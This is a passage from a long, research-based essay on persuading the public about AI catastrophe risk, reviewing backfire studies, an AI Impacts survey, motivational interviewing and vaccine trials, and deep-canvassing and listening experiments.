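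People can also learn from a message that annoys them. A listener may accept that AI researchers are worried while disliking the person who said so, and may then trust that person less without doubting the fact.

People can also accept a fact and keep their opinion. Nyhan describes studies in which partisans updated their beliefs but then assigned blame according to their politics or questioned the source of the information. In Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment, reports shifted opponents' belief in deterrence by a full point but their support for executions by only about 0.2 points.

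The most worrying exceptions involve people's willingness to act. In 2014, Nyhan and colleagues corrected the claim that vaccines cause autism. The correction did not strengthen the false belief, but the people most hostile to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate. Nyhan and Reifler found something similar for the flu vaccine a year later, but Haglin repeated the flu study in 2017 with the same methods and found no backfire. A warning about AI could in principle have the same effect, leaving the nurse slightly more worried but less willing to sign.

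These experiments mostly used text and video from strangers who made no requests. Guess and Coppock thought backfire might still occur where opponents routinely insult each other. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that experiments have found no reliable tendency for people's opinions to move away from those of a source they dislike. One follow-up found weak evidence of this tendency, but only where strong disagreement and ideological difference occurred together.

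### What an average can hide

A warning can raise average worry while making some listeners less worried. Suppose it makes 30 listeners in 100 more worried, makes 10 less worried by the same amount, and leaves 60 unmoved. An experiment cannot identify those ten, because it cannot observe the same person both with and without the warning. Guess and Coppock point out that an average change in the wrong direction proves that some people moved that way, but some may have done so even when the average moves in the right direction.

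The researchers looked in three ways for people who moved away from a message's position. They compared groups defined by starting opinion, party, ideology and how much the issue mattered to them, and found no backfire in any group. They also checked whether messages made answers more spread out, which would happen if some people moved towards a message and others moved away. The spread did not grow in the gun control experiment. It grew in parts of the minimum wage experiment, but that could also happen if everyone moved in the same direction by different amounts. Finally, they used a statistical model to estimate the effect on each participant from that person's traits. Some estimates suggested backfire, but none of those was clearly different from zero.

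False positives are also most likely in subgroups, because there are so many to test. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer list backfires among Republicans with a strong interest in politics, politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, and people worried about vaccine side effects. Researchers studying AI warnings should therefore preregister the groups they suspect will show a backfire, such as people who work for AI companies, and recruit enough people from each to measure an effect.

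### An early test on AI risk

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts ran what it called a "casual little survey" of the American public, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The survey had four rounds with about 570 participants, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then gave their estimate again.

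In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. That looks like backfire, and some of those who lowered their estimate had called the argument fairly compelling. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if the 28 people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it.

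But each argument in that round was followed by counterarguments, so many of the participants who became less worried may have been persuaded by those. The main round left the counterarguments out. The share of participants who raised their estimate was similar (20%, compared with 18% before), but the share who lowered it fell from 53% to 15%. The other 65% did not change their estimate, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. AI Impacts concluded that the counterarguments had led people to lower their estimates in the earlier round. That is plausible, although different people took part in each round and they were not randomly assigned to see the counterarguments.

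The small rise in the main round could also be due to chance. Roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time if the changes were random. The results also depended on whether people entered their estimates by typing a number, moving a slider or choosing a range such as 5–25%. Estimates changed more often with the slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who chose from ranges gave lower estimates even before they read anything.

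AI Impacts included a control argument, saying only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, and two of the real arguments did worse at raising estimates. The control is weak, because AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, and a trusting reader may have looked for a threat in it. A group that read nothing would have shown how much estimates change when people answer twice. There were also only about 45 people per argument, too few to rank the arguments reliably.

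The argument from expert opinion did worst. It was that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". A reader commenting on the post noticed that this was lower than many participants' own estimates, which averaged 24% with a median of 11%. Someone who moved from 11% down towards 5% was agreeing with the experts. Campaigners who quote a number to alarm people should first find out what those people already estimate.

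## Motivational interviewing: method, trials and limits of transfer

Arguments seldom make people more opposed to the view being argued for, so a campaign that prefers asking questions to making arguments needs evidence that asking works better. The largest body of such evidence concerns motivational interviewing (MI), which began as a way of talking to problem drinkers.

Motivational interviewing (MI) grew out of an unexpected finding in a trial published in 1980. The American psychologist William Miller had trained nine counsellors in a behavioural treatment for drinking, and supervisors ranked how well each one understood the clients. Miller and Rose's *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009) reports that the ranking predicted about two-thirds of the variation in clients' drinking after six months and a quarter after two years. The choice of treatment mattered far less. These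 figures are rough because there were only nine counsellors. Miller worked out the method in Norway, where a group of young psychologists kept interrupting his role-plays to ask why he had said what he did. He published it in 1983 and developed it further with the psychologist Stephen Rollnick.

### What the counsellor does

Motivational interviewing (MI) is for people who are ambivalent about changing, such as a man who wants to drink less but also enjoys drinking. If a counsellor argues for cutting down, the man is likely to argue against it. Rollnick, in *What Makes People Change*, describes the typical reply as "Yes… but!" and calls the counsellor's urge to fix the problem the "righting reflex". An MI counsellor resists that urge and tries to get the client to argue for the change. Practitioners use "change talk" for what a client says in favour of changing and "sustain talk" for what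 he says in favour of staying the same.

Miller and Rollnick's textbook, *Motivational Interviewing*, divides a counselling conversation into four tasks: engaging, focusing, evoking and planning.

**Engaging** means building a relationship in which the client is willing to talk. The counsellor asks an open question, one he can't answer with yes or no, such as "How does drinking fit into your week?" He says it helps him relax but his wife has started to complain. The counsellor replies with a reflection, a statement of what he seems to mean: "It helps you unwind, and it's causing trouble at home." If she has misunderstood him, he can correct her.

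**Focusing** means that the counsellor and client agree on what to discuss. The client might care more about his sleep than about his drinking. They settle on the wine he drinks on weeknights.

**Evoking** means drawing out his own reasons for change. She asks, "Why might you want to drink less during the week?" He says he snaps at his children in the morning, and she asks him to describe the last time it happened. When he mentions that he hasn't drunk on a Monday for a month, she offers an affirmation, crediting his effort: "That can't have been easy." Then she summarizes what he has said, including what he likes about drinking.

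**Planning** comes last, and only if the client seems ready. Rollnick advises practitioners to listen for the difference between "I might" and "I will". The counsellor asks what the client would like to try, and the client chooses.

The counsellor can also give the client facts. *Motivational Interviewing*, an entry in NREPP, an American register of treatment programmes, lists asking permission first as part of the method. She might ask what he knows about alcohol and sleep, ask whether she may add something, tell him, and then ask what he thinks of it.

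The method is not neutral, since Rollnick tells practitioners to nudge the conversation towards whatever they think will most benefit the patient. The counsellor asks about bad mornings rather than the pleasure of the first glass, just as the volunteer followed up the nurse's remark about triage rather than the one about hype.

### From the counsellor's words to the client's behaviour

In Miller and Rose's account of MI, training makes counsellors more empathetic and better at evoking change talk. Their clients then produce more change talk and less sustain talk, which strengthens their commitment and leads them to change their behaviour. Empathy may also directly help clients change, whatever they say in the session.

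Counsellors clearly do affect what clients say. In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a confrontational two-session check-up, a client-centred one, or a waiting list. The same counsellors delivered both styles. In the confrontational sessions, they tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and challenged any resistance. In the client-centred sessions, they listened, reflected and drew out the client's own concerns. Miller and Rose report that the client-centred sessions produced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance as the confrontational ones.

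Drinking fell by 57% within six weeks, and Miller, Benefield and Tonigan found no difference in overall effect between the two styles. But the more a counsellor confronted a client during sessions, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65). Confrontation may do harm, or counsellors may have confronted the clients who were most attached to drinking. Random assignment rules out the second explanation only for the comparison between styles, and with roughly 14 people in each group, that comparison could have missed anything but a large difference.

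It is less certain that change talk leads to change. In Miller's early studies, how often clients spoke in favour of changing did not predict what they did later. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein then rated how strong such statements were, and found that drug users whose commitment grew over the session, especially towards the end, were more likely to stay abstinent in the following year. Other researchers found that commitment also predicted how gamblers fared. But in a study of 1,055 short conversations about alcohol in a hospital emergency department, patients' statements that they could change predicted later drinking, and their statements of commitment did not.

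Amrhein's recordings, which came from a trial in which MI had no overall effect on drug use, also suggest how a session goes wrong. Among the 28% of clients who did badly, commitment dropped when the counsellor presented their assessment results, and again at the end, when the counsellor asked them to agree to a plan. Miller's manual for the trial required both steps whether or not the client was ready. A volunteer who has to finish a script and collect a signature would also have to press on with people who weren't ready.

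*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Counsellors who used more MI skills heard more change talk (r = 0.55), but also more sustain talk (r = 0.40). Longer or livelier sessions may explain some of both increases. Clients who produced more sustain talk had worse outcomes (r = 0.19), while the amount of change talk alone did not predict outcomes. Clients later reduced the risky behaviour slightly more when a larger share of what they said favoured change (r = 0.16).

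These correlations give a rough estimate of how much of MI's effect passes through what the client says. The share of a counsellor's remarks that followed MI correlated at 0.11 with the share of change talk. Multiplying 0.11 by 0.16 gives about 0.02, or a d of 0.04, which is close to zero. The true figure could be larger, because coders find it hard to rate speech consistently and most of the counsellors were already practising MI. Even so, most of any benefit from MI probably comes from something other than what the client says.

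Miller and Rose accept that the words may not cause the change. They doubt that chanting "I will change" a hundred times would help anybody, and suggest that stating a commitment may be a sign that a person has privately made a decision. If so, a volunteer may coax a listener into saying "someone should regulate this" without the listener having decided anything.

Two trials tested the chain more directly by removing part of the method. In the pilot study *Motivational interviewing*, Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 89 problem drinkers to full MI, a "spirit-only" version, or changing on their own. Spirit-only counsellors were warm and empathetic but did not steer clients towards change talk. Full MI produced more change talk, but drinking had fallen equally in all three groups by the end of eight weeks. An unplanned analysis suggested that full MI had worked faster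 in the week after the first session.

Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues (2017) repeated the test with 139 people in *Dismantling motivational interviewing* and again found equal reductions. Average drinking fell from about 30 drinks a week to 25, according to Recovery Research Institute's *Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce alcohol use*. The group without therapy still received brief advice, feedback on their drinking and encouragement to cut down, and everyone answered frequent surveys about what they drank. This support and monitoring may have been enough to reduce their drinking. The participants had also volunteered to cut down, so many had little ambivalence left for a counsellor to resolve.

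The evidence is mixed. Miller and Rose describe a 2001 trial in which a form of MI reduced heavy drinking more than nondirective counselling did. Steering may therefore help some people, perhaps those who are undecided.

### MI compared with plain advice

Whatever the mechanism, MI modestly helps people change their behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues, 2010) pooled 119 studies on drinking, smoking, diet, gambling and other behaviour. Compared with weak alternatives such as a waiting list or a leaflet, MI had an average effect of 0.28 on a scale very close to d. An effect of that size would raise a success rate of 50% to about 61%. Compared with specific other treatments, MI had an effect of 0.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

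Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023) reviewed 93 randomised trials with 22,776 people. The pattern was similar in the first follow-up period after treatment:

| MI compared with | Effect on substance use (d) | Trials | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.20 | 19 | 3,351 |
| Usual treatment, such as advice to stop and educational material | 0.07 | 14 | 3,066 |
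| Assessment and feedback, with reading material | 0.09 | 7 | 854 |
| Another active treatment, such as a drug education programme | 0.05 | 18 | 2,795 |

MI's effect was clearly different from zero only when compared with no intervention, and that advantage shrank at later follow-ups. Cochrane had moderate to no confidence in the results because 69 of the 93 trials were at high risk of bias. Although MI is meant to increase motivation, it made no detectable difference to people's readiness to change (d = 0.05 compared with no intervention). Only five trials measured this outcome.

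The comparison with usual treatment is the most useful one for a campaign choosing between the persuasive and elicitive styles, because usual treatment often meant telling people to stop. MI did about as well as usual treatment. A more recent trial in Spain was more favourable to MI. In *Effectiveness of a Motivational Interviewing-Based Intervention in Decreasing Risky Alcohol Use* (2024), health professionals in Córdoba used either MI or ordinary health advice with 268 patients. After a year, the drop in risky drinking was 16 percentage points larger with MI (margin of error 5 to 28). Patients and staff knew which approach was being used, which may have affected what the patients reported.

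MI's clearest advantage over other treatments is that it is short. Miller and Rose describe a trial with 1,726 clients in which four sessions of an MI-based therapy worked about as well as twelve sessions of either of two alternatives. This advantage matters little to campaigners, because persuasive messages are usually even shorter.

MI has sometimes worked best when combined with another treatment. In three early trials, clients who had a single MI session before joining a treatment programme were twice as likely to be abstinent three to six months later as clients who had the programme alone. Later trials that each tested MI at several clinics found benefits at some but not others.

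### What the vaccine trials found

Vaccination resembles AI risk more closely than drinking does. Parents who hesitate to vaccinate often doubt a factual claim, they may distrust the people making it, and their decision affects others.

The most encouraging results come from maternity wards. In Quebec, the paediatrician Arnaud Gagneur and his colleagues trained staff to hold MI conversations with mothers in the days after birth. The early studies had weak designs. In one, described in the review *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes*, 1,140 infants whose mothers had the conversation were compared with 1,343 whose mothers had declined it or been screened out. Mothers who decline a talk about vaccines may already be less likely to vaccinate. *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards* (Gagneur, Battista and colleagues, 2019) measured mothers' attitudes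 before and after the conversation but had no control group. Quebec began extending the programme to all its maternity wards in 2017, though researchers running a randomised trial of the method did not expect to finish measuring vaccination rates until 2019, according to the trial's protocol, *Promoting vaccination in the province of Québec*.

Verger, Cogordan and colleagues (2023), in *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*, randomly assigned 733 mothers in two French hospitals to a 10- to 30-minute interview with a midwife or to a four-page leaflet. The midwives listened without correcting the mothers, worked out why each one hesitated, and offered information on that point if she agreed to hear it. On a 100-point scale, vaccine hesitancy fell from 34.8 to 23.4 after the interview and from 33.2 to 27.6 after the leaflet. The interview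 thus reduced hesitancy by 5.8 points more than the leaflet did (a d of about 0.28). Among the mothers who had been most hesitant, the difference was 9.9 points.

This is the best evidence that an MI conversation can shift opinion on a disputed public question, but it leaves two doubts. Most mothers answered the second questionnaire on the same day as the first, while still in the ward, and some may have wanted to please a midwife who had been kind to them. The trial also compared a conversation with written material, so a midwife who spent 20 minutes explaining the case for vaccines might have done as well.

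*Pediatric Vaccine Hesitancy in the United States*, a review published in January 2025, called MI "a highly effective approach" and cited Gagneur's work. Three months later, *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake* (Opel, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger American trial that measured vaccinations and found no overall benefit. The trial randomised 24 clinics in Washington and Colorado and followed 937 children whose parents had negative views of vaccines. Clinicians in half the clinics learned PIVOT with MI, in which they first announced that the child was due for vaccines and switched to MI only if the parent objected.

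By 19 months of age, 22% of children in the PIVOT clinics had received every vaccine on time, compared with 18% in the other clinics, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The approach also made no detectable difference to how long children went without the vaccines they were due. In Washington, on-time vaccination was higher in the PIVOT clinics (30% versus 17%), but there was no such gain in Colorado, and Opel and colleagues had not planned to analyse the states separately. The trial could have missed a real effect, because results varied so much between clinics that it would have needed 62 clinics. The pandemic also stopped Opel and colleagues from checking whether clinicians used MI properly.

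Evidence for opening with an announcement challenges outreach that begins by asking people for their views. Opel and colleagues cite observational studies in which parents resisted less when clinicians said something like "Sara is due for 2 shots today" than when they asked, "How do you feel about vaccines today?" An open question invites objections that a parent might not otherwise have raised, but clinicians may also have chosen to ask the parents they expected to object. An announcement works only if the speaker has authority and the listener has a usual course of action to follow, and neither is true when a volunteer at a street stall asks a nurse to sign a petition.

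The largest trial also found no clear effect. Seal, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention*, randomised ten health facilities for American veterans. Five trained 1,575 staff in MI-style conversations about COVID-19 vaccines. Among 338,718 patients, the odds of getting vaccinated in the following year were 1.16 times as high at those five facilities as at the other five, with a margin of error from 0.89 to 1.50. The true effect could therefore be a useful gain, no change or a slight loss.

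Seal and colleagues give several reasons why the training might have failed. Some sessions lasted only ten minutes, few staff attended the monthly practice, and nobody measured how many patients had the conversation. About 78% of the patients had completed their first course of vaccines before the trial began, and most of the rest had probably made up their minds. The researchers note that MI works less well on people who feel little ambivalence.

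Short training is a problem for volunteers too. Miller and Rose describe an early study in which clinicians believed after a workshop that they had learned MI, although recordings showed only modest changes and their clients spoke no differently. In a later trial with 140 clinicians, those who only studied a manual and videos did not improve, while those who received individual feedback and coaching after a two-day workshop did. The French midwives had an online course, two and a half days of face-to-face teaching and a month of supervised practice. Campaign volunteers who get one evening of role-play are unlikely to match them.

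### Who is ambivalent about AI

Trials on drinking or vaccines can't show whether motivational interviewing would work for AI risk, because the subjects differ in ways that matter to the method. A drinker knows more about his drinking than the counsellor does, so his reasons are good evidence. But a nurse at a street stall can't learn from careful questions whether an AI system could escape human control.

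The drinker also controls the outcome, and if he stops drinking on weeknights, he gets the better mornings himself. A call from the nurse to her senator would probably not change AI policy, and any benefit would be spread across everyone. "It wouldn't make any difference" is sustain talk, but it is also a reasonable estimate, which a counsellor would miss by treating it only as reluctance.

Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction is not ambivalent about it. Much like the veterans who had already decided against vaccination, she has few doubts for MI to draw out. Asking her to explain her view at length could even do harm if sustain talk strengthens the opinion it expresses, though the correlation Magill and colleagues found does not establish that it does.

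Other people have mixed feelings. YouGov's September poll found that many Americans expected big benefits from AI even as their concerns grew. An accountant may save two hours a day with a chatbot but dislike where the technology is heading. A man with a sick daughter may want AI to speed up medical research but fear what else it will speed up. Both have reasons on each side, but neither faces an obvious decision, and giving up the chatbot would do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

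MI fits better where a person faces a choice of their own. An engineer at an AI company who worries about the work but likes the job has to decide whether to stay, speak up internally or leave. Someone else may think the danger is real and have meant for months to write to a legislator without doing it. Both situations are close to the kind of problem MI was designed for.

Many people may be in that last position, since most of the voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely did not make AI a priority. But many of them may not be ambivalent. A person who believes in a danger and feels no pull to act on it has no ambivalence to resolve, and may instead need a reason to think that acting would help. The results from Morgenstern's drinkers suggest that people who are already determined to act may do just as well with brief advice. Motivational interviewing may therefore best suit people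 between these two groups, but nobody has counted how many there are.

### A conversation about AI in the MI style

Suppose the accountant stops at the stall and says she uses a chatbot every day. The volunteer asks what that is like. She says it saves her hours, but each new version does more of her job, and she doesn't think anyone is in charge of where it's going. "You'd hate to lose it, and you don't trust the direction," the volunteer replies. She agrees and adds that she once thought about writing to her representative, but it seemed pointless.

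"What made you think of writing?" he asks. She says she has two teenagers and wonders what will be left for them. He says some AI researchers worry about something bigger than jobs, and asks if she would like to hear about it. She says yes. "Some of them think we could lose control of these systems, and that it could kill everyone," he says. "Others think that's far-fetched. What do you make of it?" She says it sounds like a film, but it bothers her that people who build the systems believe it.

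He sums up by saying that she finds the chatbot useful, worries about her children's future, finds the extinction claim strange, and thought writing was pointless. Then he asks what, if anything, she would like to do. She says she might write to her representative at the weekend.

The volunteer uses open questions, reflections and a summary, asks permission before informing, and lets her choose. His conversation still departs from proper MI in several ways:

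- The accountant did not come for help. A counsellor and client agree on what to work on, whereas the volunteer set up a stall about AI and had a letter to a politician in mind from the start.
- The most important idea came from him. Until he mentioned extinction, she was worried about jobs. MI allows a counsellor to offer information, but here the information is a contested forecast, and she has no experience of her own to test it against.
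- Her permission means less than a client's. It is awkward to tell a friendly stranger that you don't want to hear the thing he is standing there to say.
- He passed over "pointless" to ask why she had thought of writing. A counsellor might make the same move, but would do it for the client's benefit. The letter mainly serves his campaign, or the public if he is right.

He also stopped once she said she "might" write. That is weak change talk on Rollnick's scale, and Amrhein's recordings suggest that pressing her for a promise could weaken it. A better next step would be to return to the objection and ask what would make writing seem worth the trouble. If she can't think of anything, he could ask whether she would like to hear how letters have affected other laws, provided he knows.

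### Steering when the speaker has a stake

Miller and Rollnick's textbook limits when counsellors should draw out a client's own motivations to steer them toward a particular choice. The more a counsellor is personally invested in the client's decision, the less appropriate steering becomes, and it is unacceptable when the counsellor also has power over the client. For choices where the counsellor should not favour one answer, such as whether to donate a kidney, they recommend deliberate neutrality, exploring both sides with equal care. They also made compassion, a commitment to put the other person's welfare first, an explicit part of the method, without which a salesman could use the same techniques to sell a car.

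A volunteer has no power over a passer-by, but he does have a stake in her decision. If he argues that the accountant would also benefit from preventing an AI catastrophe, he assumes that AI threatens everyone, which she has not decided. She may also never learn whether her letter was a good idea, whereas the drinker can find out within weeks whether his mornings improve. The volunteer's sincerity doesn't resolve the problem, because a lobbyist who sincerely believed that regulation would delay cures could use the same questions to draw out her hopes for medicine.

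The volunteer can reduce the problem by saying at the start, "I'm with a group that wants to pause this technology, so I'm not neutral." He can ask about her reasons for doubt as carefully as he asks about her worries, and accept it if she decides to do nothing. Disclosing his position makes his intent to persuade obvious, which increases reactance, but a method meant to respect the listener's autonomy can't depend on hiding that intent.

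He could also stop steering. He would still ask open questions and reflect her answers, but follow whatever she found important, including her reasons for thinking the danger exaggerated. Morgenstern's spirit-only counsellors worked in roughly this way, and after eight weeks their clients had cut down just as much.

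## Listening and storytelling in political canvassing

Political canvassers have more in common with the volunteer at the street stall than counsellors do. They knock on strangers' doors, raise a disputed public question and hope for a particular answer. Researchers have tested one of their methods, deep canvassing, in several large experiments.

### A conversation at the door

Canvassers at the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed deep canvassing after California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008. They began by visiting neighbourhoods that had supported the ban and asking people why. Other groups later adapted the method to different causes. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes a version about immigrants living in the United States without legal permission.

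Suppose one of these canvassers knocks on the door of a retired bus driver in Fresno, California. She asks whether he would support legal status for people who came to the country illegally as children, and what he sees on each side of the question. He says they should wait their turn like everyone else. She shows interest in his answer without criticising it.

Then she tells him about a neighbour who arrived at age four and learned only as a teenager that she was undocumented. She asks him about a time when someone showed him compassion when he needed it, and he describes a supervisor who held his job open while his wife was ill. She asks whether that has anything to do with how he sees her neighbour. She hopes he will make the connection himself and say it aloud, because a conclusion he reaches himself should threaten him less than one that comes from her.

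Near the end, the canvasser corrects some common misconceptions, explains why she supports legal status, and asks the voter whether the conversation has changed his mind. The visit takes about ten minutes. She steers it as much as a motivational interviewing (MI) counsellor would, but she also supplies a story, some facts and a conclusion of her own, so deep canvassing is partly persuasion and partly a way to draw out the voter's own views.

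### Testing the method

The first famous result, a 2014 paper in *Science* by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, was fraudulent. It reported that short doorstep conversations had changed people's views on same-sex marriage. According to *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people* (2016), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, LaCour could not explain suspicious patterns in the data and had lied about the study's funding. Green retracted the paper. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two political scientists who had helped uncover the fraud, then ran a real experiment.

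Their 2016 study in South Florida involved 501 people. Canvassers told voters stories about transgender people and asked the voters about times they had themselves been judged for being different. These conversations reduced prejudice by d = 0.16 compared with a placebo conversation, and the effect lasted at least three months. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in *Gay persuasion update* (2016) that the result should make people rethink how difficult persuasion is, at least where opinion is already changing fast. He expected smaller effects in a live campaign, where both sides are trying to persuade.

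Kalla and Broockman followed this with three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters. The experiment on immigration took place in California and Tennessee in autumn 2018, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. The researchers invited 217,600 registered voters to take an online survey that seemed to have nothing to do with canvassing, and 7,870 did. Chance decided which of three conversations each person would get, and canvassers reached 2,374 of them at home:

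- The full conversation followed the pattern described above.
- An arguments-only version kept the opening question, the corrections and the arguments, but left out the exchange of stories.
- The placebo was about a minute of talk on another subject, such as housing.

The voters later answered more surveys, and none seemed to connect the surveys with the canvasser's visit. Unlike the French mothers in the vaccine trial, they had little reason to give answers that would please the person they had talked to.

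The other two experiments concerned transgender people and took place in four American cities in 2016. In one, some canvassers exchanged stories with voters and showed them a short video in which a transgender woman describes a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilet until other customers stepped in. Other canvassers showed and discussed the video but did not tell stories of their own or ask for the voter's. In the last experiment, canvassers held the conversations by telephone.

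| Subject and setting | What the conversation included | Average length | Effect among all who answered (d) | Effect among those who began the conversation (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, door (2016 study) | Both people's stories and a video | About 10 minutes | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigration, door | Both people's stories | 11 minutes | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigration, door | Arguments only | 5 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
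| Transgender people, door | Both people's stories and a video | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, door | Video story only | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, phone | Both people's stories | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 | 0.08 |

These are effects on a combined measure of prejudice and policy support. All are clearly different from zero except those of the arguments-only conversation. The difference between that conversation and the full one on immigration (d = 0.06) is also too large to be explained by chance.

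The effects are small. If half the public held a view, an effect of d = 0.08 would raise the share to about 53%. On one policy, legal status for people who came illegally as children and finished high school in the United States, the full conversation raised strong support by 4.7 percentage points. A campaign would gain one strong supporter for every 21 people who answered the door. At 11 minutes per conversation, that would take nearly four hours, not counting time spent walking between houses or knocking on doors that nobody answers.

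Gelman's concern about opposing messages was only partly right. The immigration effect persisted despite Trump's speeches, and the effects on attitudes to transgender people persisted despite an opposing advertisement that the researchers included in their surveys. But no rival group was sending deep canvassers to the same doors. The later effects were also at most half the size of the 2016 effect. Kalla and Broockman say this is probably because the canvassers were new to this kind of conversation.

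The canvasser's identity seems to matter less than campaigns might expect. Immigrant and non-immigrant canvassers both changed minds about immigration. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight experiments and found no meaningful advantage when the two people shared an age group, gender or race. The canvasser may not even have to be human. *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants* (Costello, Pennycook and colleagues) found a similar effect with a language model.

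### Too many ingredients

In the immigration experiment, the full conversation differed from the arguments-only one in several ways. Voters heard a story about an immigrant, told a story of their own, were listened to without judgment, and perhaps talked themselves into a new view. They also got six more minutes of the canvasser's attention. Any of these differences could have produced the effect, so the result is not clear evidence that listening works better than arguing.

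Kalla and Broockman considered whether length alone might explain the difference in results. They could have padded the shorter conversation with extra arguments, but a weak result might only have meant that those arguments were poor. They also noted that in the experiment with the video, the 10.5-minute conversation did no better than the 7.7-minute one.

That comparison also casts doubt on the need to draw out voters' own stories. Voters told a personal story in 69% of the conversations that were supposed to include one and 12% of the others, yet the two versions had about the same effect. Voters may therefore not need to share their own experiences if they hear a good story from someone else. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference, and the canvassers listened without judgment in both versions, so the experiment could not show whether the listening mattered.

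Canvassers reported that voters often seemed to persuade themselves. This fits the theory behind elicitive outreach, but a voter might say the same things after being moved by a story about an immigrant. As with change talk in motivational interviewing, the voter's words could reflect a change that something else caused.

### Randomising the story and the listening separately

Separating the effects of listening and storytelling takes four groups, which get both, only listening, only storytelling, or neither. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change*, used this design with 1,485 Americans. Each spoke by video for about ten minutes with a trained professional canvasser about unauthorised immigration. According to the news report *Being a 'good listener' won't help you change another person's mind* (2025), the specific policy was whether undocumented immigrants should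 pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents.

The experiment separately randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser used high-quality listening, meaning listening that is attentive, understanding and nonjudgmental in a way the speaker can perceive. In the high-quality listening condition, canvassers reflected participants' views back to them without judging, while in the other condition they were more neutral and disengaged.

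This arrangement is called a **2×2 factorial design**, and its advantage is that it can measure an **interaction**, which is how much one ingredient changes the effect of the other. If listening opens people's minds to a persuasive message, then the story should have a larger effect on people who have a good listener:

interaction = (story − no story, with high-quality listening) − (story − no story, with ordinary listening)

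The table shows two ways the experiment could have turned out, using invented averages for support on a 100-point scale.

| Conversation | If listening adds nothing | If listening doubles the story's effect |
|---|---|---|
| No story, ordinary listening | 50 | 50 |
| No story, high-quality listening | 50 | 50 |
| Story, ordinary listening | 54 | 54 |
| Story, high-quality listening | 54 | 58 |
| Interaction | (54 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 0 | (58 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 4 |

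The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, both immediately and five weeks later, and it was just as effective without high-quality listening. According to the news report, listening by itself did not significantly change opinions.

Participants thought better of a canvasser who listened well, and they gave the subject more thought. Santoro and colleagues had reviewed three reasons why listening might help persuasion: it could make people think harder, make them less defensive, or improve their opinion of the persuader. At least two of these happened, but persuasion did not increase. Extra thought may not favour the persuader, because a person who thinks harder about immigration can think of new objections as well as new reasons for sympathy. A participant can also decide that the canvasser is a decent person without agreeing with her about immigration.

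The result is strong evidence against the idea that good listening is what makes deep canvassing work, but listening could still contribute a little. Santoro and colleagues call the experiment well powered, meaning large enough to detect the effects they were looking for. But interactions are hard to estimate because they compare two differences, which combines the random error in four averages. With about 371 people in each group, the margin of error for the interaction would be around d = 0.20 in either direction. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions might halve that. Since the whole effect of a doorstep conversation about immigration was about 0.1, a campaign might value a boost from listening that was too small for this experiment to detect.

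Stories and listening may also work in the same way, since both are supposed to make people less argumentative. Santoro and colleagues paired listening with a story, and if the story had already made participants less argumentative, listening would have added little. Listening might help more with an explicit argument, which is the form most warnings about AI catastrophe take.

### Why listening does more in the laboratory

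The result is surprising because listening does affect attitudes in laboratory experiments. Guy Itzchakov, Avraham Kluger and other psychologists have run many of these experiments, and *Listening and attitude change* (DeMarree, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reviews them. In a typical experiment, a participant talks about a topic for about ten minutes. The listener is either a research assistant trained to listen very well or moderately well, or another participant, whom the researchers sometimes distract.

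People who had a good listener felt less anxious and less defensive. They were more likely to report both positive and negative feelings about the topic, but were less bothered by having both. Their attitudes became clearer to them and less extreme. When they talked about a group they disliked, they ended up less prejudiced.

Both kinds of conversation lasted about ten minutes, so length can't explain why these results differ from those of Santoro and colleagues. A more likely explanation is that the researchers measured different things. A campaigner wants opinion to move in one direction, while many laboratory studies measure how extreme or clear an opinion is.

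Suppose four people rate the danger from AI at 0, 2, 8 and 10 out of 10, and after talking to a good listener they rate it at 1, 3, 7 and 9. Every opinion is less extreme, and the average distance from the midpoint has fallen from 4 to 3. But the average rating is still 5, so a study that measured only the average would find no effect. When everyone starts on the same side, as when people discuss a group they all dislike, becoming less extreme moves the average. That could explain why listening reduced prejudice in the laboratory. If the participants in the immigration experiment held views on both sides, some softening in each direction may have cancelled out.

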